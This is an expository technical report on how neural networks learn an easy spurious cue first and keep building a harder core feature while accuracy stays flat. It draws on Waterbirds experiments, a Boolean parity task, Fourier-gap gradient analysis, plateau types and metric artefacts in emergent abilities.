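# Hidden Progress on Hard Features While a Shortcut Explains the Data

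## Shortcuts, hard features and three kinds of plateau

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, step by step, until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Hidden progress occurs when changes in the weights bring a network closer to solving its task while the usual scores stay flat. A common setting is training data in which an easy cue predicts the label most of the time and a harder feature always predicts it. Networks often learn the easy cue first and then appear to stop improving.

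The stock example of a shortcut, or spurious cue, is the grass in photographs of cows, where the animal itself is the core feature. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) showed that recognition systems identified cows on Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified cows on a beach. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that determine which of the two features a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In one test, they drew a circle and a square whose colours both carried information about the label, and made the less reliable shape larger. ResNet-18, an image network, still relied on the larger shape. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than animals do, which may be why networks use them as shortcuts.

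The standard test bed is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes, which a model must sort into waterbirds and landbirds. Its training set holds 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so the background matches the bird in 95% of the images. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a standard network that classified 93.6% of test images correctly overall, but only 74.9% in the worst of the four groups. When they trained it without the 240 mismatched images, accuracy in the worst group fell to 33.4%. Large pretrained models also do poorly in their worst groups. Roder and Schweighofer instructed Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to ignore the background, and it reached 70.6% in its worst group. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*,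 Zaazou and Thomas (2026) measured about 51% for CLIP and SigLIP 2.

If the score on the exceptions stays low throughout training, is the network learning anything about birds? *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis (2025)* tracked a network on Waterbirds, found that its accuracy on the exceptions stayed near 30%, and took this as proof that the network had failed to learn robust features.

A network can learn a hard feature and still score poorly when a shortcut misleads it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds that scored 73.8% in its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. Another network, trained on data in which the background always matched the type of bird, went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks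 could classify the birds well, but the background was overriding that ability in the final prediction.

However, these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so much of their ability to recognise birds may have come from there. The same researchers also trained networks from scratch on "Dominoes" images, which have an easy handwritten digit on top and a harder picture below. When the digit agreed with the label on every training image, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. Yet a new linear classifier, fitted to the network's internal features on balanced data, could still identify the harder picture with high accuracy when that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing. For cars and trucks, high accuracy required the network's training data to include some images whose digit disagreed with the label. A network can therefore contain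 a feature even when it scores 0% in the worst group, but these results don't show when the feature was learned. That is easier to study in a task whose hard feature is known exactly.

### Training, parity and the Boolean task

The networks in this field pass an input through one or more layers of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A last layer of weights combines the hidden neurons' values into the output.

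Accuracy is the share of examples on which the prediction matches the label. Loss is a finer penalty that also depends on how confident the output was, so it can move while accuracy stands still. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction per step. With step size η and decay ω, the update is:

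new weight = (1 − ω) × old weight − η × gradient

A parity is the product of a chosen set of input bits, each of which is +1 or −1, and its degree is the number of bits in the set. For example, the parity of the four bits (+1, −1, −1, −1) is −1 because an odd number of them are −1. Flipping any bit changes the sign of the product, so on random inputs, someone who knows only three of the four bits will guess the parity correctly half the time.

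Parity is hard to find by trial and error. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that the parities of two different sets of bits have zero correlation on random inputs, even if the sets differ by a single bit. A learner that tests candidate sets against the labels therefore gets no hint when it is close.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, turned parity into a model of shortcut learning. Each input in their Boolean task has three blocks of bits:

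- c core bits, whose parity f_c is the label;
- s spurious bits, whose parity f_s is the cue;
- u irrelevant bits, which have no bearing on the label.

The correlation strength λ is the probability that the generator draws a majority example, on which the two parities agree and the cue is therefore right. Otherwise, it draws a minority example, on which they disagree. At λ = 0.5 the cue is uninformative, and at λ = 1 it is indistinguishable from the core feature in the data.

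In one of their main settings, the cue has degree 4, the core parity has degree 10, and λ = 0.9. With 20-bit inputs, which they used when varying the cue's degree, six bits are irrelevant. The 20 bits have about a million subsets. One of their lemmas implies that only two of these subsets have a parity that correlates with the label: the core set, with correlation 1, and the cue set, with correlation 2λ − 1 = 0.8.

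Now consider a network that computes the cue perfectly and uses nothing else. An illustrative calculation gives its scores. Out of 1,000 training examples, about 900 are majority examples, all of which it gets right, and about 100 are minority examples, all of which it gets wrong. Its training accuracy is therefore 90% and its minority accuracy 0%. Balanced accuracy, measured on data where the cue agrees with the label half the time, is 50%, the same as for a coin. (Qiu and colleagues report the balanced score as a correlation, on which 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy and 0.95 to 97.5%.)

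The loss of such a network also has a lower limit. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best output based on the cue alone is log(λ/(1 − λ)) times the cue, which at λ = 0.9 gives the cue's answer a probability of 90%. The average cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for classification, is then about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a network that always gives both answers equal probability. Minority examples make up a tenth of the data but about 70% of the remaining loss, so gradient descent still has loss to reduce.

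### Three plateaus

A plateau is a long stretch of training in which a specified curve barely changes. It matters which curve is flat and what inside the network accounts for the training labels during the plateau.

On a chance plateau, the network does little better than guessing. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parity with no cue in the data. For most of them, loss and accuracy stayed near the level of guessing for a long time and then improved rapidly. A network that uses nine of the bits in a ten-bit parity predicts the label no better than one that uses none, so a partial solution does not raise accuracy. Some wide networks with polynomial activation functions still avoided the plateau, and their error fell steadily from the start. In tasks where partial solutions do help, small transformers, the type of network behind language models, often settle on one while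 their loss is flat, as Gopalani and Hu (2025) found in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*.

On a shortcut plateau, the cue accounts for most of the labels. In the Boolean task at λ = 0.9, training accuracy levels off at 90%, while balanced accuracy stays at 50% and minority accuracy at 0%. The loss stays near the lowest value achievable with the cue alone. The usual check on held-out data doesn't reveal the network's reliance on the cue if those examples come from the same source as the training examples, because the cue is right on 90% of them as well. Only a test set with a different mix of majority and minority examples reveals it. The stages are not always this distinct. With some other Boolean functions, Qiu and colleagues saw networks learn both features at once.

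Another kind of plateau occurs when a model memorises its training set. Training accuracy is close to 100% and training loss is close to its minimum, but test accuracy stays flat. The model fits the training labels using details specific to individual examples, which don't help on new ones. If test accuracy rises much later, the delayed rise is called grokking. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape (2026)* describes the pattern as near-perfect training accuracy with test accuracy at chance, followed by abrupt generalisation. In the modular-arithmetic experiments of *Sharp Minima Can Generalize (2025)*, going from 500 to 5,000 passes through the training set greatly raised test accuracy while leaving the training loss almost unchanged.

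The table gives idealised scores for the Boolean task at λ = 0.9, calculated rather than measured. The memorising network in the third row has learned neither parity.

| State of the network | Training accuracy | New data, same mix | Balanced accuracy | New minority examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance plateau | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shortcut plateau | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Memorised training set | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
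| Core feature learned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Balanced accuracy is 50% in the first three rows, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. Minority accuracy reveals the shortcut, because it drops from 50% to 0% as the network learns the cue. A flat line at zero is therefore a sign that the network has learned the shortcut.

Memorisation and shortcuts are easy to confuse because both fit the training labels without the core feature, but only a shortcut still works on new data from the same source. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a simple model with one weak core feature and hundreds of noise features that have no real relation to the label. In a sample of 400 examples, some of the noise matches the labels by chance, and the model fits it quickly, while its weight on the core feature grows much more slowly. Fitting this noise is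 memorisation rather than a shortcut, because the chance match does not carry over to a new sample.

Gning and Dohmatob also find that when their model has almost as many noise features as examples, the weight on the core feature can come close to its ideal value while test accuracy still falls short of its target. This happens because leftover weight on the noise features makes the predictions less accurate. They conclude that fitting the training set, learning the core feature and scoring well on new data are distinct events, and that the gaps between similar-looking curves can have different causes.

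The three plateaus do not cover every case. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks (2026)* reports a linear network in which the gap between training and test error closed late and abruptly, although the network could not have memorised its noisy data. Its training error had levelled off at the best fit available to a simpler solution. The paper suggests that the word "grokking" may cover several different mechanisms that look alike. This is a good reason to classify a plateau by what explains the training data rather than by the shape of the curve.

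### Fresh examples and repeated ones

Which of these plateaus can occur depends partly on how the network receives its data. In online training, every step uses a newly generated batch of examples, so the network has no fixed set to memorise. Its accuracy on each incoming batch estimates its accuracy on new data with the same mix, so the training and test curves coincide apart from sampling noise. Because more steps also mean more data, an online experiment cannot show whether a network needed more time or more examples.

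The alternative is to make repeated passes, called epochs, over a fixed training set. The network can then memorise the training examples, and its training and test accuracy can diverge. Barak and colleagues tried both methods on parity. Their main experiments were online and gave chance plateaus. With small fixed training sets and weight decay, they reliably saw grokking, in which the networks fitted the training examples first and generalised later. Both setups used the same kind of target function, so the kind of plateau does not depend on the task alone.

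Qiu and colleagues also used mainly online training, with a network of 100 hidden neurons and 64 new examples per step. For the Boolean task, their "epoch" is a block of 10,000 examples, or roughly 156 steps, rather than a pass over stored data.

Waterbirds, by contrast, has a fixed training set of 4,795 images, so a network can combine a shortcut with memorisation. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* notes that large networks can fit even randomly labelled training sets, so they can easily fit 240 exceptions. A network could use the background for the majority, memorise the exceptions, and reach 100% training accuracy while still failing on new birds in unusual places. The memorised exceptions would then add little to the loss, so gradient descent would do little to make the network rely on the bird instead of the background.

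## How gradient descent keeps building the hard feature after the shortcut is learned

A network on a shortcut plateau still makes errors, so gradient descent still changes its weights. The hard feature can grow only if those changes favour the core bits over the irrelevant ones, even though a partly correct parity does not improve the predictions. Barak and colleagues showed how gradient descent can favour the core bits. Their simplest example has one neuron and no cue.

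### The signal in a single neuron

Suppose each input has n random bits and the label y is the parity of k of them. The neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero, and all its weights start at 1. The loss is −y times the output, so it is lower when the output is large on examples labelled +1 and small on examples labelled −1.

The gradient for the weight on bit i is the average of

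−y × xᵢ × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not)

and the neuron is active when the input has more +1s than −1s. Now, y × xᵢ is itself a parity. If bit i is relevant, y already contains it, and because xᵢ² = 1 the bit cancels, which leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the multiplication adds it, which makes a parity of k + 1 bits. Both parities average to zero over all inputs, so a purely linear neuron would get no signal. The ReLU restricts the average to about half of the inputs, and there the two averages differ.

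An example worked out for this report uses five-bit inputs and the label x₁x₂. The neuron is active on 16 of the 32 possible inputs.

- For bit 1, which is relevant, y × x₁ equals x₂. Among the active inputs it is +1 eleven times and −1 five times, so the gradient is −6/32.
- For bit 3, which is irrelevant, y × x₃ equals x₁x₂x₃. It is +1 seven times and −1 nine times, so the gradient is +2/32.

With a step size of 0.1, one step moves the two relevant weights from 1 to about 1.019 and the three irrelevant ones to about 0.994. The neuron's weights already show which bits matter, even though a single ReLU neuron can't compute this parity.

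For longer inputs, counting by hand gives way to a formula. The majority function returns +1 if most bits are +1 and −1 otherwise. Its average product with a parity of j bits is its Fourier coefficient of degree j, written ξⱼ. The neuron's on-off switch equals (1 + majority)/2, so the gradient is −½ξₖ₋₁ on a relevant bit and −½ξₖ₊₁ on an irrelevant one. For an odd number of bits n, the coefficients of even degree are zero. Those of odd degree alternate in sign, and their size is

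|ξⱼ| = C((n−1)/2, (j−1)/2) / C(n−1, j−1) × C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When n is large, |ξⱼ| is of order n^(−j/2), so each additional bit costs a factor of about √n. It also follows that |ξₖ₋₁| is (n − k)/(k − 1) times |ξₖ₊₁|. In the five-bit case that ratio is 3, which matches the 6/32 and 2/32.

Barak and colleagues make this difference into a formal definition. A function has a γ-Fourier gap at a set S of k bits if

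|coefficient at S without one of its bits| ≥ |coefficient at S with one extra bit| + γ

for every choice of the bit removed and the bit added. They prove that majority has a gap of at least 0.03 × (n − 1)^(−(k−1)/2) whenever n is at least 4k, so the gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). For four relevant bits among 51, the exact formula gives a gap of about 0.002.

That difference is very small relative to the noise in the data. A single example contributes −1, 0 or +1 to each weight's gradient, so telling relevant bits from irrelevant ones takes on the order of 1/γ² examples, or about nᵏ⁻¹. Training with small batches can still accumulate the difference, because each weight follows a random walk with a slight drift. If the drift stays roughly constant, its total effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number, so the relevant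 weights eventually stand out.

The gradient changes as the weights move during training. Barak and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their theorem for two-layer ReLU networks by using batches of order nᵏ examples, so that the relevant bits emerge in a single step, after which only the output layer trains. The theorem also requires an even k and starting weights of +1 or −1. In their experiments, networks learned parities from other starting weights and with as few as one example per step. To see whether the same mechanism could explain these results, they computed exact gradients for 15-bit inputs with uniform and Gaussian starting weights, and found gaps comparable to majority's with non-negligible probability. The gap is therefore probably not an artefact of the all-ones start, although the proof does not extend to these cases.

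### Two parities in one gradient

In the Boolean task, the cue changes how often each input occurs. Compared with uniformly random bits, the probability of an input is multiplied by 1 + (2λ − 1)f_c f_s, which is 2λ when the two parities agree and 2(1 − λ) when they disagree. Multiplying this by the label f_c, and using f_c² = 1, gives

label × relative probability = f_c + (2λ − 1)f_s

So the first gradient is a sum of two gradients: the one for learning the core parity alone, plus 2λ − 1 times the one for learning the cue alone. Qiu and colleagues work out the result for each kind of bit. Relative to the gradient on irrelevant bits, and up to sign, the initial gaps are:

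- on a cue bit, (λ − ½)(ξₛ₋₁ − ξₛ₊₁);
- on a core bit, ½(ξ_c₋₁ − ξ_c₊₁).

λ appears only in the gap for the cue, so at the start of training the gap for the core bits is the same size as it would be with no cue in the data. This gap is very small because the core parity has a higher degree.

The core's gradient shrinks relative to the cue's as the input gets longer. An illustrative calculation uses a cue of degree 4, a core parity of degree 10, λ = 0.9 and 21-bit inputs, since the formula requires an odd length. The cue's main contribution to the gradient on each of its bits, (λ − ½)|ξ₃|, is about 0.0037. The core's main contribution on each of its bits, ½|ξ₉|, is about 0.00015, or 25 times smaller. With 101-bit inputs, it is about 6,500 times smaller than the cue's. For long inputs the ratio grows roughly as n^((c−s)/2), which is n³ here because the core parity has six more bits than the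 cue.

The cue has this advantage even when it isn't very reliable. With 21 bits, its main contribution is the larger one for any λ above about 0.516.

### The slowdown once the network has fitted the cue

The cue's gradient is large only until the network has fitted the cue. The output is then log(λ/(1 − λ)) times the cue, so the network gives the label the cue predicts a probability of λ. Under cross-entropy loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to its error, which is one minus the probability the network gives the correct label. This error is 1 − λ on majority examples and λ on minority examples.

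In a set of 1,000 examples at λ = 0.9, the 900 majority examples have an error of 0.1 each and the 100 minority examples have an error of 0.9 each, so each group's total error is 90. Weighted by error, the cue therefore agrees with the label on exactly half of the data, and its contribution to the gradient cancels. The core parity agrees with the label on every example, so its contribution remains.

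With no cue in the data, an untrained network would give both answers equal probability and have an error of 0.5 on every example, for a total of 500. With the fitted cue the total is 180. The gradient that builds the core feature has the same form in both cases, but it is 180/500 = 0.36 times as large. For any λ, the average error is 2λ(1 − λ) instead of ½, so the factor is

2λ(1 − λ) / ½ = 4λ(1 − λ)

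| Correlation strength λ | Error on majority examples | Error on minority examples | Core gradient relative to no cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | no such examples | 0 |

When Qiu and colleagues describe the gradient as "4λ(1−λ) smaller", they mean that the new gradient divided by the old one is 4λ(1 − λ), as their proof shows. A value near zero therefore means a large slowdown.

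At λ = 1 there are no minority examples, so the cue explains every label. As the network becomes more confident in the cue, the loss keeps falling, and both the error and the core gradient approach zero across the whole dataset. The core feature has to grow before then. Perhaps this is how the network came to encode some information about the easier core pictures in Kirichenko and colleagues' Dominoes experiments.

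For λ below 1, the core feature keeps growing, but more slowly. If the remaining neurons have the same weights with and without the cue, each core weight drifts at 4λ(1 − λ) times its normal rate. The variance of the gradient noise shrinks by the same factor, because it depends on the average squared error, which is λ(1 − λ) instead of ¼. The drift therefore takes 1/(4λ(1 − λ)) times as many steps both to reach a given size and to outgrow the noise, which is about 2.8 times as many at λ = 0.9 and 25 times as many at λ = 0.99. This is an illustrative estimate; the lemma compares gradients at one moment and does not predict training times.

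Gradient descent can learn a hard feature even from a weak signal. Barak and colleagues trained networks on a parity of three bits out of 50 while flipping 49% of the labels at random, which shrinks the Fourier gap to 2% of its normal size. The networks still learned the parity, although training took much longer with noisier labels.

The slowdown also eases as the core feature grows. Qiu and colleagues let the network combine both features and calculated the best weight for the cue at each level of confidence in the core. They found that the cue reduced the core gradient less late in training than at the start. Solving their equations for a network that is already very confident in the core shows that the cue multiplies the core gradient by 2√(λ(1 − λ)). At λ = 0.9 this factor is 0.6, compared with 0.36 at the start of training.

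Another reason an easier cue delays the core feature is that the network fits the cue sooner. The core gradient then drops to its reduced value earlier and stays there for more of the training run.

### What the argument leaves out

The calculation combines two moments, the start of training and the point when the network has just fitted the cue. Qiu and colleagues do not prove that ordinary training leads from the first to the second.

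To show that a network can learn the cue, they use layer-wise training, which takes one large step on the hidden layer, sets the weights with small gradients to zero, and then trains only the output layer. Ordinary training changes both layers throughout. Their slowdown result assumes that the network has split into two parts. One part computes the best output based on the cue, while the other, where the core feature grows, still outputs almost nothing. They saw such separate subnetworks in their experiments but expect the separation to be hard to prove.

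Another problem with the second part is that the factor 4λ(1 − λ) compares the same hidden weights with and without a cue. In an actual run, the cue dominates the gradient during the first phase, so the weights may have drifted towards the cue bits by the end of it. If so, each neuron's on-off switch is no longer a majority function, and its Fourier gap at the core bits could be larger or smaller. The factor would still apply to the neurons' current gradient, but that gradient may differ from the one at the start of training.

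### A proof for the XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow ordinary training from start to finish in a simpler task. Their core feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, which is a parity of degree 2 up to sign. The cue is a single bit, and the other bits of the d-bit input are irrelevant. They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network at once on fresh batches, and they don't assume that the network splits into subnetworks.

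Margalit Glasgow had already proved that such a network learns the XOR from only slightly more than d examples when there is no cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a nearly perfect cue prevents this. With about the same number of examples, accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples as d grows.

The proof has two main phases. In the first, the weights on the cue and on the XOR both grow by a roughly constant factor per step. The cue weights also receive a constant push from the network's starting weights, and the corresponding push on the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of about √d. The cue weights therefore get a large head start, but they do not yet slow the growth of the XOR weights.

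In the second phase, which takes up most of training, the network becomes confident on the majority examples. Its errors on them shrink, and the XOR weights' growth rate falls exponentially with the network's confidence. As in the calculation for the parities, little error is left to build the harder feature once the cue explains most labels.

"Nearly perfect" is a strong condition here because the minority share, 1 − λ, must fall towards zero faster than 1/log d. (LaBonte and Muthukumar use λ for the minority share, the reverse of Qiu and colleagues' usage.) The theorem also covers only a limited number of steps, comparable to what the network would need to learn the XOR without a cue. It shows that the cue delays learning the XOR, but not whether the network would learn it with more training.

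For a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only simulations and an idealised model. They simulated networks of 10 neurons on 100-bit inputs. In a run with a 10% minority share, the cue weights kept rising and the XOR weights stayed small. With a large enough minority share, the cue weights rose and then fell, and several neurons learned the XOR around step 500. The network separated into neurons for the cue and neurons for the XOR, as Qiu and colleagues had assumed.

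The idealised model follows a single neuron that has already fitted the cue. Its XOR weight grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to

2λ(1 − λ) × log(λ/(1 − λ))

with λ again the share of examples on which the cue is right. The first part of this expression is the average error that remains after the network has fitted the cue. The second part comes from the neuron's output weight, which is larger when the cue is stronger and speeds up everything the neuron learns. Going from λ = 0.9 to λ = 0.99 therefore slows the XOR by a factor of about 4, compared with 9 for the core gradient in Qiu and colleagues' calculation. In the idealised model one neuron holds both features, whereas Qiu and colleagues put them in separate neurons, so it isn't surprising that the two disagree on the size of the slowdown.

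A proof now shows that ordinary training learns the cue first and that the cue then suppresses the core feature, but only for one pair of very simple features and an almost perfect cue. No one has yet proved that the core feature later emerges when λ is, say, 0.9, or that any of this holds for parities of degree 4 and 10.

### Is training just a random search?

A simpler possible explanation for a long plateau followed by sudden success is that batch noise moves the weights at random until they happen to hit the solution, and nothing accumulates in the meantime. Barak and colleagues tested this explanation on parities without a cue. Their results bear on shortcut plateaus because the gradient that remains after the network has fitted the cue has the same form as the gradient for a parity alone.

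Barak and colleagues first looked at when training succeeds. A random search with no memory is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some of its runs should finish very early. In a million runs of such a search, about 10,000 would finish within the first hundredth of the average time. The researchers ran training a million times and saw no successes near the start, though some runs took much longer than usual.

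Next, they started several runs from the same initial weights and gave each run different random batches. The runs had similar loss curves and finished at similar times. If learning were a search driven by batch noise, the finishing times should have been very different. Most of the variation between runs came from the initial weights.

The effect of width is even harder to explain as a random search. If every neuron searched independently, a network with a thousand times as many neurons should finish about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues varied the width from one neuron to three million, on parities of three bits out of 30, 40 or 50, with 1,000 runs per setting. Beyond a certain width, extra neurons no longer shortened the typical training time and mainly made very slow runs less common.

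The growth of training time with problem size also counts against a search, though less cleanly. Random weights land near the solution with a probability that falls exponentially in n, so a search through weight space should take exponentially long. On small problems, the observed times grew only as a power of n, with an exponent that depended on k. A search through all sets of k bits would scale that way, but nothing in the network's design or starting weights directs it toward small sets. The exponent also increased for larger n, which would not happen in a search through sets. Barak and colleagues suspect it increased because the weights drift from their starting point, which changes the gradient, before they have accumulated enough signal.

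All of this is strong evidence against a search with no memory, but weaker evidence for the Fourier gap in particular, since other gradual processes could also produce late, predictable success. It also leaves some room for luck in the starting weights, rather than in the batches. In the theorem for two-layer networks, a neuron is useful only if its starting weights on all k relevant bits have suitable signs, so the required width grows roughly as 2ᵏ. Once a network has enough such neurons, adding more helps little, because each one still has to accumulate the same small differences in its gradient.

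## Why loss and accuracy can stay flat while the hard feature grows

The weights on the core bits can grow for most of training before loss or accuracy changes. The core feature's contribution to the output is a product of several weights, so it stays tiny until all of them are fairly large, and the loss stays flat early in training. Later, the loss falls but accuracy stays flat, because the network's answer on a minority example doesn't change until the core feature outweighs the cue.

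### A product of small weights

Barak and colleagues designed an idealised network, the disjoint-PolyNet, so that they could solve the early phase exactly. It divides the n input bits into k equal blocks, takes a weighted sum of the bits in each block, and multiplies the k sums together. The label is the parity of k bits, one from each block, and the input contains no cue. Each block therefore has one relevant weight.

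The loss is the same as in the one-neuron example, −y times the output. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient on every irrelevant weight is exactly zero, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If all the weights start at 1 and the training steps are infinitely small, the relevant weights stay equal, and their common value v obeys

dv/dt = v^(k−1)

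For k = 4 the solution is

v = 1/√(1 − 2t)

which becomes infinite at t = 0.5. The weights take 75% of that time to reach 2 and 99% of it to reach 10.

Even at v = 10, the network may still be close to guessing. In each block, the relevant bit adds v to the sum with the correct sign, and the irrelevant bits add random noise. If the noise is larger than v and has the opposite sign, the block's sum has the wrong sign. The prediction is wrong when this happens in an odd number of blocks. The table below is an illustrative calculation for k = 4 and 1,000 irrelevant bits per block, where the noise is typically about √1,000, or 32.

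| Relevant weight v | Share of the time to blow-up | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 99% | 50.2% |
| 20 | 99.75% | 52.5% |
| 50 | 99.96% | 80.8% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 99.7% |

For any k of at least 3, the weights reach v after a share 1 − v^(2−k) of the time. Accuracy only starts to improve noticeably when v is comparable to the random amount, which is about √(n/k). Substituting this for v gives the form of Barak and colleagues' plateau theorem. Of the time the network needs to reach perfect accuracy, it spends a share of at least

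1 − O((n/k)^(1−k/2))

with an error of 49% or more. As the input gets longer, this share approaches 100%. The theorem also covers random starting weights, as long as the product of the relevant ones is positive, which happens half the time.

The theorem is about errors, but the loss has a similar plateau when the starting weights are small. The average loss here is −v^k. If the weights start at 0.1 and k = 4, the core feature lowers the loss by 0.0001 at the start, by 0.0016 after 75% of the time to the blow-up, and by 1 after 99%. Over the same period, 1/v² falls linearly and reaches zero at the blow-up, so anyone who could see the weights could predict when the plateau would end.

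Real training takes finite steps on random batches, which also change the irrelevant weights. Barak and colleagues prove that a disjoint-PolyNet still learns the parity under these conditions, even from one example at a time, if the step sizes follow a suitable schedule. They also tracked the weights of more ordinary networks, including one with ten ReLU neurons. The loss visibly fell only after the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones.

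Similar plateaus occur in tasks other than parity. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes research on networks with small starting weights, in which training passes near a series of saddle points. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall in some directions. The loss curve alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops, and the network computes a more complex function after each drop. Researchers have proved this pattern for linear networks and for some two-layer networks on particular data, but whether it holds throughout the training of deeper networks is still an open problem.

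### Wide networks with no plateau

Barak and colleagues trained networks to compute the parity of three bits out of 50, using neurons that cube their weighted sum instead of applying a ReLU. The error fell faster in wider networks and with larger batches, and the plateau disappeared with 1,000 neurons and large batches. ReLU networks had plateaus at every batch size.

Barak and colleagues leave the reason open. One possible explanation is that cubing a weighted sum of bits produces a small amount of every three-bit parity, including the correct one. The output layer can then combine these small amounts from a thousand neurons before the hidden weights grow. A ReLU neuron contains much less of any three-bit parity at the start, so the output layer could not do the same with ReLU neurons. Whatever the reason, whether loss and accuracy show the hard feature's growth can depend on the network.

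### When the loss falls but accuracy doesn't

Once the core feature has a measurable effect on the output, the loss begins to fall. For a network that has already learned the cue, Qiu and colleagues write the output as

output = γ_s × cue + γ_c × core

where the cue and the core parity are each +1 or −1, and γ_s and γ_c are the strengths with which the network uses them. The two terms reinforce each other on majority examples and oppose each other on minority examples. The average loss is therefore

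−λ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

where φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts an output into a probability. The network gets a minority example right only if γ_c is larger than γ_s.

The next table illustrates this formula with λ = 0.9. For each γ_c, γ_s takes the value that minimises the loss, as if the network constantly readjusted its reliance on the cue. The losses are ordinary cross-entropy in nats (natural-log units).

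| Core strength γ_c | Cue strength γ_s | Loss on the training mix | Balanced loss | Minority loss | Minority accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.240 | 0.83 | 1.57 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.168 | 0.55 | 1.02 | 0% |
| 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.121 | 0.38 | 0.69 | about to change |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.073 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 100% |

The two strengths become equal at ½ log 17, or about 1.42. By then the loss has fallen by 63%, from 0.325 to 0.121, but training accuracy is still 90% and balanced accuracy is still 50%.

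In this illustration, all minority examples flip at once because the formula gives the core feature the same strength on every input. In a real network the strength varies, so some examples would flip earlier and accuracy would rise more gradually. A real network might also be slow to reduce its reliance on the cue. If γ_s stayed at 2.20, the loss would fall to 0.080 before any minority example flipped.

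The fall in the loss can be hard to see at first. When γ_c reaches 0.1, the loss on the training mix is only about 0.018 lower than at the start. In batches of 64 examples, the loss fluctuates by about 0.08 because some batches contain more minority examples than others. An average over 10,000 examples fluctuates by only about 0.007, so the change is visible. The fall is harder to see when the cue is stronger. At λ = 0.99, the loss starts at 0.056 and falls to 0.012 before any minority example flips, a change that would barely show on a plot that begins at 0.69.

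Minority loss is a more sensitive measure. At γ_c = 0.1 it has already fallen by 0.16, about nine times as much as the loss on the training mix. Balanced loss also falls more than training loss, because minority examples make up half of the balanced data. Both can therefore show progress while accuracy is flat.

However, minority loss also falls if the network becomes less confident in the cue. Halving γ_s from 2.20 to 1.10 with no core feature lowers minority loss from 2.30 to 1.39 but raises loss on the training mix from 0.325 to 0.40, so both losses are worth checking. In the Boolean task, 0.325 is the lowest loss a network can reach on fresh data without the core feature, so a loss reliably below 0.325 means the network is using the core feature.

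None of these losses helps much while the core feature's contribution is negligible. Suppose γ_c were a product of ten weights, one for each core bit, and each weight had grown to 0.5. Then γ_c would be about 0.001, and the loss on the training mix would be lower by about 0.0002. Distinguishing that from chance would take more than 50 million examples. Minority loss would fall by less than 0.002, which a slight drop in the network's confidence in the cue could also cause. At this stage, only measurements inside the network can reveal the growth.

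### Are the jumps an artefact of the metric?

A metric that counts only complete successes can make gradual improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) models this with a continuous hidden score and a threshold. If the benchmark measures only how often the hidden score exceeds the threshold, a small change in that score can produce a large jump in the benchmark result.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this argument against claims that language models suddenly gain abilities as they get larger. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets the whole answer right is p⁵, which rises from 3% to 59% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition.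 Accuracy on whole answers seemed to jump with model size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smaller models scored above chance.

They also found that more than 92% of the abilities earlier work had labelled as emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct.

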